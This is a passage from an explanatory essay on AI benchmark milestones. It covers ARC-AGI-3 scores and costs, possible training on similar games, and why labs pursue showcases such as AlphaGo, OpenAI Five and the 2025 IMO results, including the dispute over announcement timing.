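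Keeping that record also cut the cost of a run at maximum reasoning from about $26,100 with the Standard harness to about $17,300 with the Provider Adapter. Even the cheaper run cost about $315 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they finished.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that it was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. If it used memory features like those in the Provider Adapter harness, its score was only a tenth of a point higher than its predecessor's. A perfect score on the Standard harness would be a much bigger advance.

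### Had the models practised on similar games?

The private games kept developers from tuning a harness to the exact test. A company could still generate thousands of games with small coloured grids, hidden rules and levels that get harder, and train its model on those. The designers made each game different, but all of them have the same kind of screen, a few controls and fixed rules, so a model could learn useful habits from similar games.

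The best evidence of such training comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and that its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

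Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning, and that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty at all. Opus 5 could also have learned common puzzle rules from ordinary text about games, but that wouldn't easily explain why it improved much more on one set of unfamiliar games than on another.

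*Schema* offers some evidence on a different worry, that models had learned from the published games. It reports that models whose training data ended before those games came out scored up to 30% on the official harness. The top score was probably Opus 5's. If so, Opus 5 reached it without training on the published games, although Anthropic could still have made similar games for training, based on the three released for the 2025 trial.

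At maximum reasoning with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The organisers had expected AI to need more exploration than people even when it could finish a game. Astra's efficiency could mean that it learns faster, or that it explores less because it already knows what such games tend to be like. Its notes precisely track objects, rules and plans in a shorthand of its own, but they don't show how it learned to do this.

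Two further tests could help separate the two explanations. Testers could change the colours, screen size and controls of the existing private games, which would lower the scores of a model that had learned only the look of ARC-AGI-3. A model that had learned its typical rules might still do well, so testers could also commission games from designers who had never seen ARC-AGI-3 and compare how much each new model improved on both sets. If scores rose sharply on ARC-AGI-3 but barely on the new games, practice on lookalikes would be the more likely cause.

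A similar rise on both sets would be good evidence of a general gain at interactive puzzles, even if the company had trained its model on thousands of other games. That training would be domain work, and its benefits would extend to games that nobody had prepared the model for. Only tests outside games could show whether the improvement went further. ARC Prize similarly considers Astra's result a major advance but not proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals that much of the real world lacks.

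## Why do AI developers chase prestige milestones despite the cost?

The developers behind the best-known wins made little or no money from prizes. Google put up the $1 million prize for AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol and gave it to charity after AlphaGo won. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) awards no prize money. Developers usually say they want to test research ideas or make progress towards general intelligence. The plans they made before a win are better evidence of their motives than interviews afterwards, when almost any project can look far-sighted.

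### Investors, customers and governments

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was pitching IMO gold to investors in 2021, four years before his company achieved it. Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital remembers seeing it on his slides and thinking it seemed far away. After the 2025 result, Altman said that when OpenAI started, this had been a dream but "not one that felt very realistic", according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

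The Dota project also mattered to OpenAI's funding. In August 2017, an early version that played one-on-one beat leading professionals. OpenAI was then discussing whether to set up a for-profit company to raise more money. Elon Musk, then a major donor, already knew the team well but still reacted to the public win. In an email that OpenAI later published, he wrote that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event".

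DeepMind had less need to impress investors because Google already owned it, but Google had products to sell. In May 2016, two months after AlphaGo's match in Seoul, Google revealed its own AI chips and pointed out that AlphaGo had run on them.

A public match is persuasive because a weak system would probably lose in front of everyone. AlphaGo did lose one of its five games. The 2025 IMO attempts were less risky, since the companies could have kept quiet about a bad score.

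DeepMind says that more than 200 million people watched the match against Lee. SRS Networks' *AI Superpower-China Competing with the US*, a company blog post, gives about 280 million for China alone. The counting methods may differ, but neither source describes one.

The effect on governments is better documented. Days after the match, South Korea's president, Park Geun-hye, announced about $860 million of investment in AI by 2020. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* quotes her as saying that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught the country the importance of AI before it was too late. Officials can hardly have prepared such a programme in a few days, so the match probably sped up or enlarged plans they already had. The economist Park Dae-keun told the NZ Herald that the government had paid little attention to AI before the match.

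China's reaction is harder to trace. Axios (2017) reported that the authorities blocked live coverage when AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. That July, the government published a plan to catch up with the United States in AI by 2020 and lead the world by 2030. Quartz and CNAS (2017) link the plan to AlphaGo, but they rely on the same two unnamed professors, who had advised the government and spoke to *The New York Times*.

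The timing also suggests that Ke's defeat was not the starting point. MIT Technology Review's *China’s Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country’s AI Future*, published a week after the match, reports that China had added AI to its innovation strategy earlier that year. Lee's defeat in 2016 could still have influenced that decision.

Private investors also put money into AI. Kai-Fu Lee, who invests in Chinese technology companies, writes in *AI Superpowers* that Chinese investors supplied 48% of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017, passing American investors for the first time. He presents this as a response to the government's plan, but the plan came out halfway through the year. Very little of this money went to DeepMind, whose publicity had helped persuade two governments to fund potential competitors.

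### Recruits, deadlines and research

AI companies come to the IMO partly to meet the contestants. El País' *Cómo los gigantes de la IA intentaron tomar al asalto* (2026) reports that the companies compete with leading universities to recruit contestants. When OpenAI announced its score, Alexander Wei mentioned that the company employed many former contestants. No company has said how many people joined because of a milestone, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

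Letting researchers pursue ambitious goals may also help developers keep them. Noam Brown told Sequoia Capital that some colleagues doubted Wei's idea but thought he should be free to try it. But a famous result also makes the researchers behind it attractive to other employers. Brown and Wei went to OpenAI after Cicero, and John Jumper went to Anthropic after AlphaFold.

A contest gives a team a deadline it can't move. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Wei described the last few months before the IMO as a "mad dash." His teammate Sheryl Hsu said that pushing for that particular goal had been inspiring. The deadline also led the team to skip some work. Wei told Sequoia Capital that the style of the model's proofs was "a little atrocious" because such a small team had not spent much time on readability.

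At least at DeepMind, evidence from before the wins supports the research motive best. In January 2016, before the Seoul match, Demis Hassabis wrote that games were a good testing ground and that he hoped to extend AlphaGo's methods to problems such as climate modelling. During the match, a film crew recorded him telling his colleague David Silver that DeepMind could now solve protein folding. DeepMind's protein work started later that year. Hassabis has since said he looks for problems with a vast number of possible solutions, a clear measure of success and plenty of data or a good simulator. Go and protein structure both fit these criteria, but he gave this account after both successes.

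OpenAI chose Dota 2 because it was popular on the streaming site Twitch, ran on Linux and let programs control the players. The last two features made research easier, while popularity mainly helped to attract an audience. In June 2016, five months before choosing the game, OpenAI had published a goal of training a single agent to play a wide variety of games. OpenAI Five, the system it built for Dota 2, played only that game, so the project that drew the publicity was narrower than the original goal.

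By 2025 OpenAI was more careful to connect its showcase with its other work. Wei said mathematics was a good proving ground because people can usually agree on whether a proof is correct, while it is harder to agree on whether a poem is good. Hsu said everything the team did also had to be useful for building general intelligence and better products. Both spoke after the win, but the team's use of the same infrastructure as OpenAI's other projects supports their account.

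### Who announced first?

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google had the same International Mathematical Olympiad score, and they had very little to gain scientifically from announcing it a few days early. Their behaviour is therefore good evidence of how much they cared about being first.

The contestants sat the papers on 15 and 16 July. On 17 July the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, emailed the graders to ask who would volunteer to mark AI companies' solutions as well. He told El País that he had thought of it as marking six more entries on top of about 600. The graders, who were unpaid and short of sleep, objected. They asked the companies to:

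- keep any results private for at least a week after the closing ceremony;
- contribute money to the IMO if they would profit from the marking;
- be fully open about how their models worked.

Dolinar says the organisers accepted the first request and asked the companies they had invited to wait a week. El País lists OpenAI among those companies and reports that it did not reply, while the others agreed. Harmonic, another AI company, said publicly that the IMO Board had asked it to wait until 28 July, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*.

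OpenAI announced its score on 19 July, at about six in the evening in Australia. According to *IMO 2025*, a grader's account (sragavan99, 2025), this was within an hour of the students receiving their medals. In an explanation that Willison reproduces, Brown says he had spoken to an IMO board member, who asked him to wait until after the ceremony. He says nobody asked OpenAI to wait longer, and that the IMO had approached the company only about the Lean version of the contest.

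Google announced its own score on 21 July, a week before the date Harmonic had mentioned. Hassabis said Google had respected the board's original request and now had permission to publish. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind told Axios the company had waited for certification out of respect for the students.

Dolinar's and Brown's accounts conflict mainly over whether anyone told OpenAI about the later date. Both could be honest if the message went to someone else at OpenAI, or only to companies that had agreed to take part. Outsiders would need to see the messages to settle it. Even by Brown's account, OpenAI published almost as soon as the board member's request allowed.

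Google kept to the organisers' terms but still brought its announcement forward. sragavan99 describes employees of another, unnamed AI company bringing laptops to the dinner after the ceremony and asking graders to mark their model's solutions on the spot. The previous year was calmer. In *openai claiming gold medal results*, a discussion started by Jiang (2025), Oliver Nash, who worked on Google DeepMind's 2024 entry, recalled that the team had promised to share nothing until the contest was over.

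The word "official" caused a second argument. Hassabis said that IMO coordinators had officially graded Google's proofs. Without naming a company, sragavan99 calls such claims "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a few individual graders is different from having everyone responsible for the contest endorse the marking. According to Zira Daily (2025), the IMO said that companies had "privately tested closed-source AI models" on the problems. Jurnalul reports that the 2026 contest had a stricter arrangement, with the same procedure and deadline for every company.

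### What does a showcase cost?

For a small laboratory, one showcase project can use much of the computing budget. In 2018 OpenAI was renting 128,000 processor cores to train OpenAI Five. At roughly one cent per core per hour, about the list price for spare capacity at the time, the cores would have cost more than $900,000 a month. A full year would have cost about $11 million, more than OpenAI's entire cloud-computing bill of $7.9 million for 2017.

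Budgets have since grown enormously. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Most of the $5 billion went on experiments and other research rather than the final training of released models. At that rate, one per cent of two months' research computing would cost about $8 million.

OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing its 2025 IMO entry used, but NVIDIA's 2026 entry gives a rough idea. Each of its reinforcement-learning runs used almost 1,100 chips. Assuming a run lasted a month and each chip cost $5 an hour, it would have cost about $4 million, or 0.08% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing. A large laboratory could pay for dozens of such runs without changing its overall plans much.

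These figures exclude the work that a contest entry shares with other projects. Brown said OpenAI had spent months collecting, selecting and training on high-quality mathematical data, which would also go into future models. The company has not published the olympiad's share of that cost.

Skilled researchers may be scarcer than chips. OpenAI's core team was small, but it included Brown, who had worked on o1, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what he would otherwise have done in those months. Longer reasoning also slows research. Brown pointed out that if a model thinks for a month, each test of it takes a month.

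Little evidence suggests that the IMO delayed OpenAI's products. GPT-5 came out a few weeks later, without the olympiad model's new abilities. Altman said OpenAI would not release a model with those abilities for many months. The wait could reflect safety testing, running costs or the work of making an experimental model pleasant to use, but OpenAI didn't say which. Google expected a quicker release, and Luong described its IMO model as very close to the main Gemini model.

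The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gave AI companies six carefully made, secret problems and an audience, and the companies didn't pay for most of the work behind them. The IMO costs about €3 million a year to run, according to El País, and relies on sponsors, governments and volunteers.

### A decision with invented numbers

A laboratory deciding whether to pursue a milestone could start with

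net value = p × (V + M) − A

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of the publicity, M is the value of methods it can reuse, and A is what the same people and computers would be worth in their best other use. The amounts below are invented, in millions of dollars:

| | Purpose-built system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity, V | 30 | 30 |
| Reusable methods, M | 10 | 1 |
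| Chance of success, p | 40% | 25% |
| Best other use, A | 20 | 1 |
| Net value | −4 | +6.75 |
| Chance needed to break even | 50% | About 3% |

The laboratory should try the general-purpose model rather than build the special system, even though the general-purpose model is less likely to succeed. It is training that model anyway, so the attempt takes only a few weeks of extra work. The real odds may have looked similar at OpenAI. Brown says that two months before the IMO, a colleague put the chance of gold at less than one in three. The Decoder reports that prediction markets gave AI less than a 20% chance of winning gold in 2025, on slightly stricter terms.

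The formula undervalues purpose-built systems because a failed project can still produce useful methods. If the laboratory gains methods worth $10 million whether it wins or loses, the purpose-built system is worth 0.4 × 30 + 10 − 20, or $2 million, which makes it worth building. The prospect of learning a lot can therefore justify an expensive project that might lose, whereas a laboratory that mainly wants publicity needs to be confident of winning.

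The value of the general-purpose attempt depends on being first and on being able to hide a failure. If a rival's earlier announcement cuts the publicity from $30 million to $3 million, the net value falls to zero. If a public loss would do $9 million of damage to the company's reputation, a 75% chance of losing also reduces the net value to zero.

The low figure for A may also be misleading, because a company can make a showcase look almost free by counting only the final weeks. Suppose the laboratory had earlier spent $8 million on olympiad training that it would not have done otherwise. A then rises to $9 million and the net value falls to −$1.25 million, unless that training also improves the products.

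### Do showcases mislead more than they reveal?

Epoch AI argued that anyone who had followed the field learned little from the 2025 IMO results. Two months earlier, Google had announced that Deep Think had solved a medium-hard problem from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, so experts already knew that AI could solve some problems of this level. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, a mathematician objected to the comparison with students, because a model that makes many attempts and submits the best is like a group of students who work separately and hand in only their best solution.

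Some coverage made progress look more sudden than it was. Scientific American's interview with Wei and Hsu says that a year earlier, language models like OpenAI's had struggled with elementary mathematics. But Huang mentioned to the same team that 15 months before the IMO, OpenAI's models had scored 12% on the AIME, a difficult American school contest. That score was poor, but the questions were far beyond elementary mathematics. Many newspapers also reported that AI had won a medal, which El País calls false because OpenAI had not officially entered and had claimed only gold-level performance.

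OpenAI had caused similar confusion in 2019, when it showed a robot hand solving a Rubik's cube. A neural network controlled the fingers, while a conventional program worked out which turns to make. OpenAI explained this in its paper, but a viewer could easily assume that the network had learned to solve the puzzle.

It is harder to show that prestige milestones draw effort away from more important problems, because nobody can observe what the researchers would have done instead. OpenAI's IMO team was too small to change the company's direction by itself. The concern is more serious across a field, if many laboratories choose targets for the same reason and none of them work on problems that lack a clear score or audience.

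A public test can reveal faults that a developer's own tests have missed, which is the best reply to the critics. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo internally for months before the match with Lee. In the fourth game, Lee played an unexpected 78th move and AlphaGo answered badly. Hassabis reported during the game that AlphaGo's value network still gave it about a 70% chance of winning at move 79, and that the estimate collapsed only around move 87. DeepMind then had a specific fault to work on, and everyone watching knew about it.

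The live StarCraft game that AlphaStar lost and OpenAI Five's defeats at the 2018 world championship were informative in the same way. In each case, the developer had committed to playing before it knew the result.

### Stopping, or never starting

What developers do after a win also hints at their motives. DeepMind withdrew AlphaGo from competition after it beat Ke Jie in 2017, when there was nobody stronger left to play, but kept using Go for research with AlphaGo Zero and its successors. It ended AlphaStar's public matches while some people were still better at StarCraft, giving up the chance to announce a win over the world champion. Both decisions fit the view that DeepMind wanted a test bed as well as publicity.

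OpenAI retired OpenAI Five in April 2019, soon after it beat the world champions. About two years later, OpenAI closed its robotics team. The team's robot hand had solved the hardest scrambles of the Rubik's Cube only about 20% of the time, so there was plenty left to improve, but the publicity was not enough to keep the project going. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the team, said OpenAI could make faster progress in areas where data was plentiful.

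Anthropic was not among the companies that El País says the IMO invited in 2025, and it announced no score. Staying out doesn't seem to have held back its models much. In Dang and colleagues' proof-checking loop, Claude Opus 4.6 did almost as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro on olympiad-style problems. Anthropic may have trained its models on olympiad mathematics anyway, so it didn't necessarily avoid the cost of preparation. It gave up the publicity, but later in 2026 it was competing with OpenAI over famous open problems.
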